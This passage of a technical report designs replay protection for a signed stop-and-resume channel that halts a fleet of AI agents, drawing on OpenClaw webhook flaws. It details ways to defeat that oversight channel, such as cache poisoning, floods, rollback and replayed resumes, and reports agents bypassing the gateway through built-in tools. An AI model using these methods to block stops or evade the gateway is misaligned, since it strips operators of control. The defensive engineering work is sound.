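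A quota for each sender is better, because an attacker with the stolen key can fill only that key's quota, and dispatchers' commands still get through. A supervising program that sends 20 commands a second needs 280 entries, so a quota of 1,000 leaves plenty of room. For 100 senders, this takes 4 megabytes. OID4Pay already keeps a separate list of identifiers for each key, which makes it easy to count a sender's entries.

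When a sender reaches its quota, the gateway cannot complete the check for copies, so it applies the defaults for doubtful commands. It refuses that sender's permissive commands but obeys its stops, even though it has no room to record them. At worst, an attacker could replay a stop within the next few seconds.

Instead of refusing every such command, the gateway can delete the sender's entry with the oldest timestamp and then refuse any permissive command from that sender with that timestamp or an older one. This narrows the acceptance window for only that sender and still blocks replayed commands, but it may also refuse a legitimate command that was delayed in transit.

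The gateway needs the same rules if the cache's storage fails. Shibboleth's *Class ReplayCache* has a single setting for this case. That may be enough for logins, but on a control channel it would either let replayed resume commands through or block genuine stop commands.

### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter records identifiers more compactly, in a row of $m$ bits that all start at 0. To add an identifier, the gateway applies $k$ hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an identifier, it looks at the same $k$ positions. If any bit is 0, the identifier is new. If they are all 1, the gateway has probably recorded it, but other identifiers may have set those bits by chance. The gateway therefore catches every copy but sometimes mistakes a new message for a copy.

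After $n$ identifiers, the probability of this mistake is approximately

$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k.$$

With the best choice of $k$, the memory needed per entry is

$$\frac{m}{n} = \frac{\log_2(1/p)}{\ln 2}.$$

For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 new messages, this gives about 14.4 bits per entry and 10 hash functions. The fleet's 700 entries would fit in about 1.3 kilobytes, compared with 28 kilobytes for full hashes.

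This error rate is acceptable for a resume, because the dispatcher's software signs another one with a new nonce, and the chance that the filter mistakes both for copies is about one in a million. It is unacceptable for a stop, because a retry keeps the same identifier, matches the same bits and is refused every time. Each of the three gateways also has its own filter, so there is about a 0.3% chance that at least one refuses a new stop and leaves part of the fleet running. A gateway that uses a Bloom filter must therefore obey stops regardless of the filter's result.

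The error rate rises quickly with extra traffic. If a filter designed for 700 entries receives 1,400, it wrongly flags about 1 new message in 17 as a copy. With 70,000 entries, nearly every bit is 1 and the gateway refuses almost every message.

The gateway cannot delete one identifier from a simple Bloom filter, because several identifiers may share a bit. It can instead use two filters, adding new identifiers to the newer one and checking both. Every 14 seconds it discards the older filter and starts an empty one, so each entry lasts between 14 and 28 seconds. This doubles the memory and roughly doubles the error rate. The hash functions should also use a secret random value, or a sender could choose identifiers that set as many bits as possible. Kerberos already uses a random value for its hash tables.

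A Bloom filter may be worth using on a robot with a few kilobytes of free memory. On a gateway, it would save less than 30 kilobytes in normal use, which is too little to justify mistakenly refusing even one genuine command.

### Collisions between random identifiers

An exact cache mistakes a new message for a copy only if its random identifier happens to match one of the $n$ entries. With 128-bit identifiers, the probability of this is

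$$\frac{n}{2^{128}} = \frac{700}{3.4 \times 10^{38}} \approx 2 \times 10^{-36}.$$

Over a year of the fleet's traffic, the chance of any such collision is about 1 in $3 \times 10^{26}$. A robot short of memory could store 64-bit hashes of longer identifiers, which would raise the chance to about 1 in 17 million a year at the fleet's rate.

These odds hold only with a good source of randomness. A small device that starts its random number generator in the same state at every boot will produce the same identifiers each time, and a gateway that still stores the earlier ones will treat the device's new commands as replays.

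## Recognising the same message across encodings, restarts and servers

A processed-identifier cache works only if the gateway files every copy of a message under the same entry and every other message under a different one. The text that names an entry is its cache key, which is unrelated to the secret key that signs messages. If two copies of a resume command produce different cache keys, the gateway treats the second copy as new. If a stop command produces the same cache key as an earlier message, the gateway drops the stop as a copy.

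OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, has had both problems. It can handle phone calls and chats through webhooks, which are signed messages that another company's server sends when something happens, such as a caller speaking. Between versions 2026.2.23 and 2026.4.2, its developers fixed at least nine flaws in how it handled repeated webhooks. The advisories describe possible attacks but report no real ones.

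### When copies look like new messages

OpenClaw gave each event from Twilio, a phone service, a new random identifier whenever it converted the event into its own format, so a copy never matched the original. The fix was to keep the identifier that Twilio had assigned, according to GCVE's *GHSA-VQX8-9XXW-F2M7* (2026). For a receiver to recognise copies this way, the identifier has to come from the sender. The developers also added a token that ties each change in a call's state to the current turn of that call. A stale event now fails even if the cache misses it, much as a resume fails if it names an old stop.

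A second flaw in the Twilio connection was that OpenClaw read the identifier from a header that the signature didn't cover, so anyone with a recorded message could change the identifier without invalidating the signature. PT Security's *PT-2026-25458 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) shows that two separate checks for duplicates relied on this header, so both failed together. Since the fix, OpenClaw derives the identifier from signed material while verifying the message and passes it to later stages so they don't have to read it again.

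A cache has to calculate its key from exactly the data that the signature check used, and OpenClaw failed to do this with both versions of the signature from Plivo, another phone service. Version 2 signs the basic web address and a nonce. OpenClaw calculated its cache key from the full address, including the query string (the list of parameters at the end), which could be changed without invalidating the signature. GitLab's *GHSA-cg6c-q2hx-69h7* (2026) describes this flaw, which was fixed in version 2026.3.23. With version 3, OpenClaw sorted the parameters before it checked the signature, but calculated the cache key from the address as it arrived. The same parameters in another order therefore passed the signature check and looked new to the cache. The fix, which GCVE's *GHSA-8689-GM9G-JGR6* (2026) dates to version 2026.3.28, was to use the sorted address for both.

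OpenClaw's replay check for a third phone service, Telnyx, counted the same signature as two distinct requests if it arrived once in Base64 and once in Base64URL. These are ways of writing bytes as text that differ only in two characters and in padding, and OpenClaw's signature check accepted both, as NVD's *CVE-2026-41351* (2026) records. Decoding the signature to bytes first would remove this difference. A signature is still a poor cache key, because in some schemes, including the widely used ECDSA, anyone can turn a valid signature into a different valid one for the same message. Using it as the key would also make every re-signed retry of a stop look like another stop.

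### When different messages look like copies

OpenClaw kept one cache for all accounts on the chat service Zalo and identified each event only by its name and message number. A replay on one account could therefore suppress a genuine event on another, according to GitLab's *GHSA-fqrj-m88p-qf3v* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2026-41362* (2026) adds that an attacker who controlled one account's webhook could do this deliberately.

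OSV's *GHSA-hhq4-97c2-p447* (2026) covers the same code change but classes the flaw as a way around replay protection, and Mondoo describes attackers delivering duplicates to sibling targets. Suppression is the more convincing explanation, because a cache key that leaves out the account makes the software refuse too many messages, not too few.

Version 2026.3.31 gave each target its own entries, but messages from different chats or senders could still collide and disappear without an error. OSV's *GHSA-rxmx-g7hr-8mx4* (2026) lists the fix in version 2026.4.2, which added the missing details to the cache key.

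On a control channel, a collision like this can cause a missed stop. Suppose an attacker has stolen a signing key that is valid only for heartbeats, and can also read a dispatcher's stop on its way to the gateway. The attacker puts the stop's identifier in a heartbeat, signs it, and gets it to the gateway before the stop arrives. If the cache key doesn't include the sender, the gateway treats the stop as a copy of the heartbeat. Long random identifiers don't prevent this, because the attacker can copy the identifier without guessing it.

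### Severity scores

The remaining flaw was in how the record was stored. OpenClaw's connection to Nextcloud Talk, a chat program, checked signatures correctly but kept no lasting record of the messages it had processed. A captured message could work again after a restart or once the replay window had passed, according to OSV's *GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w* (2026). The developers gave each account a record that survives restarts, and made the software check for replays before acting on a message.

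The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. Two of the scores below come from VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.23* and *OpenClaw < 2026.3.28*. CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0 calculate scores differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

| Flaw | Score and CVSS version | Source of score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier at each conversion | 6.9, medium (4.0) | VulnCheck | 2026.2.23 |
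| Record lost at restart | 5.3, medium (4.0) | OSV | 2026.2.25 |
| Identifier from an unsigned header | 3.7, low (3.1) | PT Security | 2026.2.26 |
| Cache key from the unsorted address | 8.2, high (4.0) | VulnCheck | 2026.3.28 |
| One signature in two encodings | 6.3, medium (4.0) | NVD | 2026.3.31 |
| Accounts not separated, rated as suppression | 4.3, medium (3.1) | GitLab | 2026.3.31 |
| Accounts not separated, rated as replay | 2.3, low (4.0) | OSV | 2026.3.31 |
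| Chats and senders not separated | 6.3, medium (4.0) | OSV | 2026.4.2 |

The scores are a poor guide for a control channel. The unsigned header and the unsorted address both let a copy of a phone event pass as new, yet the first scores 3.7 and the second 8.2, mostly because the raters assumed no loss of integrity in the first case and a high loss in the second. The restart flaw alone has two scores, 4.8 in GitLab's *CVE-2026-28449* (2026) and 5.4 in GitLab's *GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w* (2026).

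OpenClaw's maintainers rated the encoding flaw as low severity because "signature verification still held", according to PT Security's *PT-2026-32288 · Npm · Openclaw*. An attacker could therefore only repeat genuine messages. That may be a minor problem for phone events, but on a control channel the repeated message might be a resume command. An operator should rate such a flaw by the most harmful command it lets someone repeat.

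### What the cache key must contain

All of these cases except the lost record lead to the same rule. The gateway should calculate the cache key as

$$k = H(\text{sender}, \text{receiver}, \text{identifier}),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and the signature covers all three values. Each value also needs a canonical form, meaning a single agreed way of writing it. RFC 8446, the 2018 standard for TLS 1.3, has a similar rule for the early data that a client may send in its first packets. A server that records those first messages to detect replays must derive its storage key only from the parts it has validated.

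Using the identifier alone could confuse messages from different senders that share the same identifier. A hash of the whole message would change with each retry of a stop, so each retry would be treated as a new message.

The receiver is whatever has to act on the message once. If a command raises the limit of agent 12, the receiver is agent 12, whichever gateway handles the command. A fleet stop has three receivers, because each gateway has to halt its own agents. If the gateways share a cache and the cache key leaves out the receiver, the first gateway to process the fleet stop halts its agents, but the other two ignore it as a copy, and about 1,300 of the 2,000 agents keep running.

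The gateway must also mark where each of the three values ends when it joins them. Otherwise, sender "ops1" with identifier "23" and sender "ops12" with identifier "3" both become "ops123". Writing each value's length in front of it prevents this.

There are two sound ways to reach a canonical form. The sender can sign the exact bytes of the message, and the gateway can check those bytes, parse them once and give the result to every later stage. Or both sides can convert the message to canonical form before signing and checking. aiAuthZ, Kodathala's design, takes the second approach. Both sides write the signed fields as JSON, a common text format, with the field names sorted and the spaces removed. The signed fields include the user and the session but not the gateway, so two gateways with separate nonce stores could each accept the same message. To prevent this, the design requires gateways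 to share one store.

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, use canonical encoding for a gate that checks a robot's actions against a signed mission. They require each mission to have exactly one encoding in bytes and no two missions to share an encoding. The signed data includes the robot's identity, so a mission for one robot is not valid on another. It also starts with a fixed tag, so a signature made for another purpose can't be reused to authorise a mission. A control channel also needs such a tag if dispatchers use the same key to sign commands and other data, such as log entries.

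The gateway has to finish the replay check before it changes anything. OSV's *CVE-2026-41337* (2026) describes a Plivo flaw in which a replayed message changed the stored origin of a live call before OpenClaw rejected it. A gateway would have the same flaw if it updated a sender's address or latest timestamp from a message it then refused.

### After a restart

If the gateway keeps its cache only in memory, it loses the cache when it restarts and treats every message still in the acceptance window as new. Operators can deal with this in three ways.

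One way to keep the record of used commands through a restart is to write it to disk, as OpenClaw now does for Nextcloud Talk. The gateway must confirm that a command's identifier is on disk before it obeys any command that permits something. If it obeyed first and crashed before saving the identifier, it could accept the same command again after restarting. An ordinary server can easily do this at 50 messages a second. OpenClaw had little alternative for Nextcloud Talk, whose signature covers a random value and the message body but no separate timestamp, so the record has to last as long as the secret key.

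The gateway can instead refuse messages signed before it started. If it starts when its clock reads $S$, the obvious rule is to refuse every timestamp up to $S$, but this leaves a gap. A message accepted just before the restart could have had a timestamp up to 4 seconds ahead, so the limit must be

$$S + F = S + 4 \text{ seconds}.$$

A sender whose clock matches the gateway's then has to wait 4 seconds before its messages pass, and one whose clock is 4 seconds behind has to wait 8 seconds.

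The third option is to wait one full window. Under RFC 8446, a newly started server should reject early data for as long as its recording window overlaps the time of start-up. For the fleet, the wait is $W + F$, or 14 seconds. By then, every message the gateway accepted before the restart has expired.

The table shows how each method would treat a stop if the gateway made no exception for stops.

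| Method | Stop signed before the restart, arriving after it | Stop signed just after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Record on disk | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Refuse messages signed before start-up | Refused, even if the sender resends it | Refused if signed in the first 4 to 8 seconds |
| Wait one full window | Refused, and expired by the end of the wait | Refused for 14 seconds |

Waiting suits TLS because a refused client can complete the normal connection and send its data again, which takes only one more round trip. A resume has a similar fallback, since the dispatcher's software can answer a challenge instead, but a stop has none. If one gateway controls 667 agents and each acts every 5 seconds, refusing stops for 14 seconds allows nearly 1,900 more actions. An attacker who could crash the gateway every 14 seconds could block stops indefinitely.

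A gateway should therefore obey stops from the moment it starts, whichever method it uses, even though an attacker might then get a recent stop obeyed a second time. For all other commands, the disk record is the best choice because it causes no delay and still works if the clock is behind after a restart. The other two methods fail in that case, since a message accepted before the restart may appear to come from the future and become valid later. If the gateway can't read its record, it can confirm the time and then fall back on the 14-second wait for commands that permit something.

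None of this helps a stop that arrives while the gateway is down. The console gets no acknowledgement and has to keep signing and resending the stop. Whether the agents can act in the meantime depends on the order in which the gateway starts its services:

1. It reads the stops in force from disk and stays in the stopped state if it can't.
2. It begins accepting stops.
3. After allowing time for consoles to resend, it lets the agents' calls through to the model and their tools.
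4. It begins accepting resumes and other commands that permit something.

With this order, agents that depend on the gateway for every call can't act before the gateway can receive a stop. The pause in step 3 works only if the consoles resend often enough. If they resend every second and each message arrives within 6 seconds, a 7-second pause is enough.

The arrangement fails if an agent can act without going through the gateway. In tests with two agent programs, Kodathala found that when their built-in shell, file and web tools stayed enabled, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. Such an agent would keep acting through a restart, so the operator has to disable the built-in tools or block the agent's other network routes.

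### Restored snapshots

Administrators often save a snapshot of a server before an update and restore it if the update goes wrong. Restoring the snapshot, which engineers call rollback, removes everything that the gateway recorded after the snapshot was taken. This defeats the disk record because the file is still readable and nothing in it shows that entries are missing.

Timestamps limit the harm when the identifier cache loses entries. If an administrator restores a snapshot from two hours ago, nearly all the missing identifiers belong to messages that have expired, and only messages from the last 14 seconds can still be replayed. This protection disappears if the clock rolls back too. When a virtual machine is restored together with its memory, its clock may briefly continue from the time of the snapshot, making recorded commands from two hours ago look fresh.

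Records without an expiry time are more vulnerable when a gateway is restored from a snapshot. A stop issued after the snapshot is lost, so the agents would start running again. An approval used since then appears unused again, and an old configuration version can replace a newer one. Challenges can also fail if the snapshot includes the state of the random number generator. The restored gateway may then issue the same values as before, and an attacker who recorded the earlier resume already has a signed answer.

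The gateway can't detect a rollback from its own disk, because any counter stored there has rolled back too. One way to detect it is to increase a start number each time the gateway starts and report it to the other two gateways. If gateway 1 finds start number 41 on its disk and the others have recorded 43, somebody has restored an old copy. This method misses a snapshot restored with its memory, because the software resumes without starting again. For that case, many virtualisation systems provide a generation identifier that changes when someone restores the machine. The gateway should check it while running.

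After detecting a rollback, the gateway should halt its agents, fetch the current stops and configuration versions from the other gateways, create new challenge secrets and wait until old messages have expired. A person should then decide whether to resume the agents. This causes a false stop after every restore, but administrators plan most restores and can choose when they happen.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker can't reuse an old mission, assuming nobody tampers with the registry of used nonces. An administrator who restores the registry from last night's backup unintentionally breaks that assumption.

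### Several gateways

The simplest arrangement for three gateways is to give each its own agents and cache. Every command names the gateway that should act on it, and the signature covers that name. The other two gateways reject any copy sent to them, without needing a shared record.

An operator may instead let any gateway command any agent, so that two can take over when the third fails. The gateways then need a shared store of identifiers, and a race between two of them can let a replayed command through. Suppose a command to "raise agent 12's limit by 10" reaches gateway 1, and an attacker sends a copy to gateway 2 at the same moment. Both gateways check the store before either has recorded the command's identifier. Both then record it and obey, and the limit rises by 20.

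The remedy is an operation usually called "set if absent". The store writes the cache key only if it isn't already there, checking and writing in one indivisible step. It then reports the entry as new to one gateway and as already existing to the other. Kodathala's gateway does this with Redis, a widely used in-memory database, and sets an expiry time in the same operation. The software also has a substitute, meant for development, that runs inside a single gateway. An operator who left it on with three gateways would have three separate records, and each would be lost at a restart.

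A shared entry has to last longer than a local one because the gateways' clocks may disagree. A message with timestamp $T$ can first pass at a gateway whose clock is 2 seconds fast, when the true time is $T - 6$. It can last pass at a gateway whose clock is 2 seconds slow, when the true time is $T + 12$. The lifetime is therefore

$$14 + 4 = 18 \text{ seconds}.$$

This worst case requires a sender whose clock is 6 seconds fast, which exceeds the fleet's limit. But the acceptance window would still admit the sender's message, and the extra 4 seconds add only 200 entries to the cache.

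The gateway can crash between recording a command and carrying it out, so the order of these steps matters. For a resume, an approval or a higher limit, the gateway should record the command's identifier in the store before acting. If it crashes in between, the command has been used up without being carried out, and the dispatcher signs another. For a stop, the gateway should halt the agents before recording the identifier. If it recorded the stop first and then crashed, another gateway could treat the retry as a duplicate and ignore it.

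A lost reply from the store causes a similar problem. Suppose gateway 1 writes an entry, gets no reply and tries again. The store reports that the entry already exists, and the gateway refuses a genuine command because of its own first attempt. If each entry includes the gateway's name and a random number for that attempt, the gateway can recognise its own entry and accept the command.

### When the shared store fails

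If the gateways can't reach the store, they can't tell whether another gateway has already accepted a command. A gateway that receives a stop should carry it out anyway. It halts its agents, writes the stop to its own disk, acknowledges it, and copies the record to the store when the connection returns. The console should also send every stop directly to all three gateways, because one gateway can't pass a stop to the others when the store is unreachable.

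While the store is unreachable, the gateway should refuse a resume, even one with a valid challenge, because another gateway may have received a newer stop that this one hasn't. An attacker who cuts off the store can therefore delay the restart but can't block a stop. If the failure lasts for hours, the operator can query each gateway directly for the stops in force, then authorise a resume for each one with its own challenge. Approvals and higher limits can wait until the store is back.

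A store can also come back with entries missing. Redis normally confirms a write before copying it to the backup server. If the main server fails in between, the backup takes over without the latest identifiers, which has the same effect as a small rollback. The gateways should treat a change of server like a restart of the store and spend 18 seconds refusing any command that permits something and relies on the store's record.

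## The order of checks when the channel is flooded

For each message, a gateway can compare the timestamp with a clock in nanoseconds, but checking the signature takes tens of microseconds or more. Anyone who can reach the endpoint can force the slower check by sending random bytes in place of a signature, which takes almost no effort and requires no key. Running the checks in the right order removes part of the attacker's advantage, but a wrong order can let an attacker block a genuine command with a single forged message.

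### What a signature check costs

RCAN's messages use Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. Benchmarks usually give its running time in processor cycles. The project page of lib25519 (2024), a cryptographic library, compares it with OpenSSL, which many servers use. eBATS's *Measurements of public-key signature systems on one machine* (2026) covers a 2022 Intel processor, and Mysten Labs' *Verify/Ed25519 (History)* gives a time directly. The other times below are converted from cycles, assuming clock speeds of 3 GHz for the Intel processors and 1.2 GHz for the Cortex-A53, a small processor that a cheap robot might use.

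| Processor and software | Source | Cycles per check | Time | Checks per second per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Golden Cove, OpenSSL | lib25519 | 320,673 | 107 µs | 9,400 |
| Intel Golden Cove, lib25519 | lib25519 | 95,452 | 32 µs | 31,400 |
| Intel Core i3-1215U | eBATS | 102,423 | 34 µs | 29,300 |
| Not stated | Mysten Labs | Not stated | 56 µs | 17,800 |
| Cortex-A53, OpenSSL | lib25519 | 537,285 | 448 µs | 2,200 |

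Now let an attacker send 100,000 forged messages a second to one gateway that uses OpenSSL. Checking all the signatures would take

$$100{,}000 \times 107\ \mu\text{s} = 10.7 \text{ seconds of computing per second},$$

or nearly 11 cores. A gateway with four cores can check about 37,400 messages a second, so if it drops the excess at random, a genuine message gets through with a probability of 37%. If the attacker floods all three gateways like this, a stop sent once to each has only a 5% chance of reaching the whole fleet. The gateways' earlier limit of 1,000 messages a second was lower because it covered all the work on a message, including the connection, the disk write and the reply.

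A quick first check helps if the flood consists of recorded messages. If the gateway takes 1 microsecond to compare the timestamp and look up the identifier, it can reject all 100,000 messages a second using a tenth of one core. Verifying the signatures on the fleet's 50 genuine messages a second takes another 0.5% of a core.

But a forger can write the current time and a new random identifier in every message. All 100,000 then pass the quick checks, and the gateway needs 11 cores again. Faster software helps, but lib25519 would still need more than three cores. Checking signatures in batches roughly halves the computation each one needs, but one forgery makes a whole batch fail, so this doesn't help when nearly every message is forged.

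A better filter is a MAC on every message in addition to the signature. Each sender shares a separate MAC key with each gateway, which checks the MAC first and discards the message if the MAC is wrong. An intruder who steals a gateway's MAC keys can get past its filter but still can't sign a command. Checking a MAC adds little work. In *TurboRetry*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a server that had to check a small token before doing other work. The server withstood 209,000 attack packets a second with unprotected tokens, 207,000 with tokens protected by HMAC, a common type of MAC, and only 38,000 with Ed25519 signatures.

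The filter's one risk for stops is that a console with an outdated MAC key would fail it. The gateway should therefore check the signature even if the MAC is wrong, when it has processing time to spare. The outdated key then matters only during a flood.

### How an early replay check can poison the cache

RCAN 1.5 requires robots to run the replay checks before verifying the signature, so that a flood of replayed messages doesn't force a computationally intensive check on every packet. This reasoning is sound for replayed messages, especially on a small robot, where verifying about 2,200 messages a second would occupy a whole core, but the order doesn't help against forgeries with new timestamps and identifiers.

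It is dangerous for the robot to record the identifier during this early check, because nobody has verified the message yet and a forger can write anything in it, including another sender's name. In an attack called poisoning the cache, someone who sees a dispatcher's command to lower an agent's spending limit copies its sender and identifier into a forged message and gets that to the gateway first. The gateway records the identifier, then rejects the forgery for its bad signature. When the genuine command arrives, the gateway refuses it as a copy, and the agent keeps its higher limit.

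If identifiers are predictable, the attacker doesn't need to see the command. If a dispatcher numbers messages 1,041, 1,042 and so on, a forger can use up the next thousand numbers in advance. Retrying a blocked stop doesn't help, because retries keep the original identifier. A gateway that relied on the cache would refuse every retry for 14 seconds, and the attacker could then send another forgery. RCAN's exemption for fresh emergency stops avoids this problem, but resumes aren't exempt.

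Recording a message before verifying it also lets an outsider fill the cache. At 100,000 forgeries a second, RCAN's default cache of 10,000 entries fills in a tenth of a second. Per-sender quotas make this worse if the gateway counts unverified messages, because the forger can send them under a dispatcher's name and use up that dispatcher's quota.

RCAN's sample code calls the cache once, before verifying the signature, and shows no later step that records the identifier. If that call both checks and records the identifier, the robot is open to poisoning. An operator can test for this by sending a command with a bad signature, followed by a correctly signed command with the same identifier. The robot should obey the second command.

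### Look up first, record later

IPsec prevents forged packets from poisoning the replay window by checking each packet's sequence number before verifying the packet, but updating the window only afterward. Under Kent's RFC 4303, the receiver may discard a packet with a repeated number before doing any cryptography. If the number is new, the receiver must verify the packet before changing the window. Otherwise, a forged packet numbered 4,000,000,000 could move the window so far ahead that the receiver would reject every genuine packet as too old.

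The first lookup only saves work, and Kent considers it unnecessary for receivers that can run the cryptographic check as fast as packets arrive. The genuine sender's protection comes from recording each packet only after verifying it.

The same rule applies to anything else a receiver remembers. Robben and Vanhoef's *Security Testing of WireGuard Implementations* describes what could happen if a WireGuard program failed to authenticate the timestamp in a connection request. An attacker could scramble the encrypted timestamp in a recorded request so that it decrypts to a meaningless and usually much later time. The program would store this as the sender's latest timestamp and refuse the sender's genuine requests, much as in the lockout caused by a false clock. This is not among the failures the paper reports in eight WireGuard implementations. On a control channel, a forged resume must likewise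 not mark a challenge as used.

If a gateway looks up a message before checking its signature and records it only afterward, two copies that arrive together can both pass the two checks. The recording step therefore has to be the same "set if absent" operation that settles races between gateways.

An attacker can still use the gap to waste computing time. If messages wait in a queue, thousands of copies may pass the lookup before the gateway has checked the first one. The gateway should repeat the lookup when it takes a message off the queue, just before the signature check. This second lookup rejects most of the copies using almost no computing time.

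### The full order

The gateway handles most commands in this order:

1. Check the size and format. Discard anything over a few kilobytes or not in the expected form.
2. Compare the timestamp with the acceptance window.
3. Look up the identifier in local memory without recording it. For a resume, also confirm that its challenge exists and is unused.
4. Check the MAC, if the channel uses one, and then the signature.
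5. Check that this sender has the authority to give this command to these agents.
6. Record the identifier with "set if absent", and refuse the command if the entry already exists. For a resume, mark the challenge as used in the same indivisible step.
7. Carry out the command and acknowledge it.

The costs in the next table are rough estimates, apart from the signature check.

| Step | Cost | What an attacker gains if the operator moves it |
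|---|---|---|
| Size and format | Under 1 µs | After the signature: each forged megabyte takes a millisecond or more to hash |
| Timestamp | A few nanoseconds | After the signature: every old recording costs 107 µs |
| Cache lookup | About 0.1 µs | After the signature: every recent copy costs 107 µs |
| Signature | 107 µs | After recording: a stranger can poison or fill the cache |
| Authority | Under 1 µs | After execution: the holder of a heartbeat key can resume the fleet |
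| Atomic recording | About 1 ms in a shared store, perhaps several on disk | After execution: two copies at once can raise a limit twice |
| Execution | Depends on the command | Before the signature: any stranger can command the agents |

The lookup in step 3 has to use the gateway's own memory, because if the gateway queried the shared store about every unverified message, the flood would reach the store too. A copy of a message that another gateway has already accepted will pass this local lookup, but the shared store catches it in step 6.

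Some messages that fail the timestamp check still need a signature check, because the gateway has to record genuine messages dated in the future, and a console with a slow clock needs a signed refusal that gives the gateway's time. The gateway can put these messages in a separate queue and check at most 100 a second, which takes about 1% of a core. During a flood, a console with a bad clock may wait a long time for its correction.

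A re-signed stop needs an exception in step 3, because it has a known identifier but a newer timestamp. The gateway must verify its signature before extending the cache entry, or a forger could keep entries in the cache indefinitely. If the cache also holds a hash of the verified message, the gateway can skip the signature check for an exact copy, because identical bytes always give the same result.

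Refusing messages can fill storage and leak information. RCAN requires robots to write every replayed or stale message to the audit trail. At 200 bytes per entry, a flood of 100,000 messages a second would produce 72 gigabytes of logs an hour. The gateway should count the unverified messages it rejects and log only a small sample of them, but log every refusal of a correctly signed message in full. RCAN also defines separate error replies for repeated and stale messages. An unverified sender who receives these replies can find out whether the robot has already accepted a particular identifier, so the gateway should not reply to messages it hasn't verified.

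### Stops take effect before the gateway records them

For a stop, the gateway reverses the last two steps, halting the agents before it records the command. If it recorded the command first and crashed before halting the agents, another gateway could ignore the retry. Recording first would also make the stop wait for the disk or the shared store, which a flood can overload. If the gateway waited 2 seconds for an overloaded store to reply, its 667 agents could take about 267 more actions.

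The gateway has to add the new stop to its in-memory list of stops in force when it halts the agents. If it waited for the disk write to finish, a resume that clears an older stop could arrive first. The gateway would then find no other stop on its list and restart the agents.

The gateway can halt the AI system before writing the stop to disk, even though a crash between the two steps would leave it with no record of the stop when it restarts. The gateway acknowledges a stop only after the write, so the console keeps resending it, and the 7-second pause after start-up gives the resent stop time to arrive.

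Obeying a stop before checking its signature would save only 107 microseconds and let anyone halt the fleet. The queue causes a longer delay during a flood. Each second of the flood adds 10.7 seconds of signature checking, which takes four cores 2.7 seconds, so the delay keeps growing. A separate queue for stops doesn't solve this by itself, because the attacker can label every forgery as a stop. The MAC filter has to come before the queue, so that forgeries never enter it.

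### Making senders prove their address

A gateway could also block the addresses that send junk, but an attacker can put a false source address on a UDP packet, and blocking that address might shut out the dispatcher who really uses it. TCP connections, including ordinary HTTPS, already require the sender to receive a reply before the heavy computation begins. Protocols that run over UDP need their own way to verify the sender's address.

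Donenfeld (2017), in *WireGuard*, describes a proof that WireGuard uses only when a receiver is overloaded:

1. The sender asks to open a connection.
2. The receiver does not process the request. It replies with a cookie, which is a MAC of the sender's address made with a secret that changes every two minutes.
3. The sender repeats the request and adds a MAC made with the cookie as its key.
4. The receiver recalculates the cookie, checks the MAC and then does the costly work.

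A sender with a false address never receives the cookie. The receiver stores nothing for each request, so a flood can't fill its memory. Every request must also have a first MAC made with the receiver's public key, and WireGuard doesn't reply if that MAC is wrong. The cookie reply is smaller than the request, so an attacker can't use it to multiply traffic towards a victim.

QUIC, the transport protocol beneath HTTP/3, has a similar mechanism called Retry. The server answers a client's first packet with a token, and the client must return it before the server begins its cryptographic work. In the test by Wu and colleagues, a server without Retry withstood only 28,000 attack packets a second. Retry with HMAC tokens raised that limit more than sevenfold. Signed tokens raised it by only about a third, because the server was again doing heavy cryptographic work for unverified clients.

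Retry can also run on a separate device in front of the server, as *QUIC Retry Offload* (Duke and Banks, 2022) proposed. Wu and colleagues built a version on a programmable network card that handled 3 million attack packets a second without loss. They warn that in a simpler design, where the device and the server share no keys, the server can't take over if the device fails. On a control channel, a hardware fault could then cause a missed stop.

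Both methods add a round trip, which makes connecting slower. The Go library *quic* leaves address validation off by default. It also accepts a Retry token for only 5 seconds. In the fleet, the token may take 6 seconds to reach the console and another 6 to return, and a console with a connection that slow would never get through. The fleet's limit has to be at least 12 seconds.

A cookie is also a challenge, and a stop must never depend on a challenge. Consoles can avoid that dependence by connecting before anyone needs a stop and keeping the connection open. WireGuard starts renewing a connection after 120 seconds and stops using the old one after 180, which leaves time for about 12 attempts at 5-second intervals. A console that connects only when someone presses the stop button could lose 5 seconds in a flood, because Donenfeld specifies that a cookie reply must not by itself trigger another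 request, and the console has to wait for its next attempt.

Cookies don't prove who the sender is. An attacker who controls 10,000 machines can get a valid cookie for each and send 10 messages a second from every one. *Amplification attack using retry tokens and spoofed addresses*, a post to the QUIC mailing list, raises the concern that an attacker who can watch the network may also replay somebody else's token. Robben and Vanhoef found that BoringTun, Cloudflare's version of WireGuard, calculated the cookie from the address without the port, so clients behind one shared internet address could use each other's cookies.

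Proxies cause a more serious problem by hiding clients' addresses. A 2026 post to the WireGuard mailing list, *WireGuard obfuscation & active probing*, describes a proxy that makes all clients appear to have the same address. Under load, WireGuard limits requests with a valid cookie to 20 a second from that address, so one attacker can block every user. An operator who puts a load balancer in front of the gateways should ensure the gateways still receive the senders' real addresses.

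### Keeping strangers off the endpoint

Forged messages take the least work to handle if they never reach the gateway's software. An operator can put the override endpoint on a private network and admit only the dispatchers' consoles and the supervising programs. WireGuard can provide such a network over the internet. Each machine has its own key and a fixed list of internal addresses, and every packet that leaves the tunnel comes from a machine with an accepted key. A firewall rule can then restrict the endpoint to traffic from the tunnel. The agents should have no access to this network, since one of them could be the attacker.

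The rule is only as reliable as the tunnel software. Robben and Vanhoef found that wireguard-lwip, a version for small devices, checked a packet's destination address instead of its source address. Any machine with an accepted key could therefore pretend to be another, and a robot using this version might have accepted a sensor's packets as coming from a dispatcher's console. The developers have since fixed the flaw. The signature on each command would still have exposed such a forgery, so commands need signatures even on a private network.

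A tunnel also gives attackers another way to cut off the channel. WireGuard sends its replies to the outside address that the latest genuine packet came from, so that users can move between networks. An attacker who can watch the traffic can resend a packet with a false source address and, if it arrives before the original, divert the replies. Robben and Vanhoef confirmed on Linux that doing this to both ends cuts them off from each other until somebody reloads the correct address. None of the eight implementations let the operator prevent this by locking the address, so the fleet needs a second path for stops outside that tunnel.

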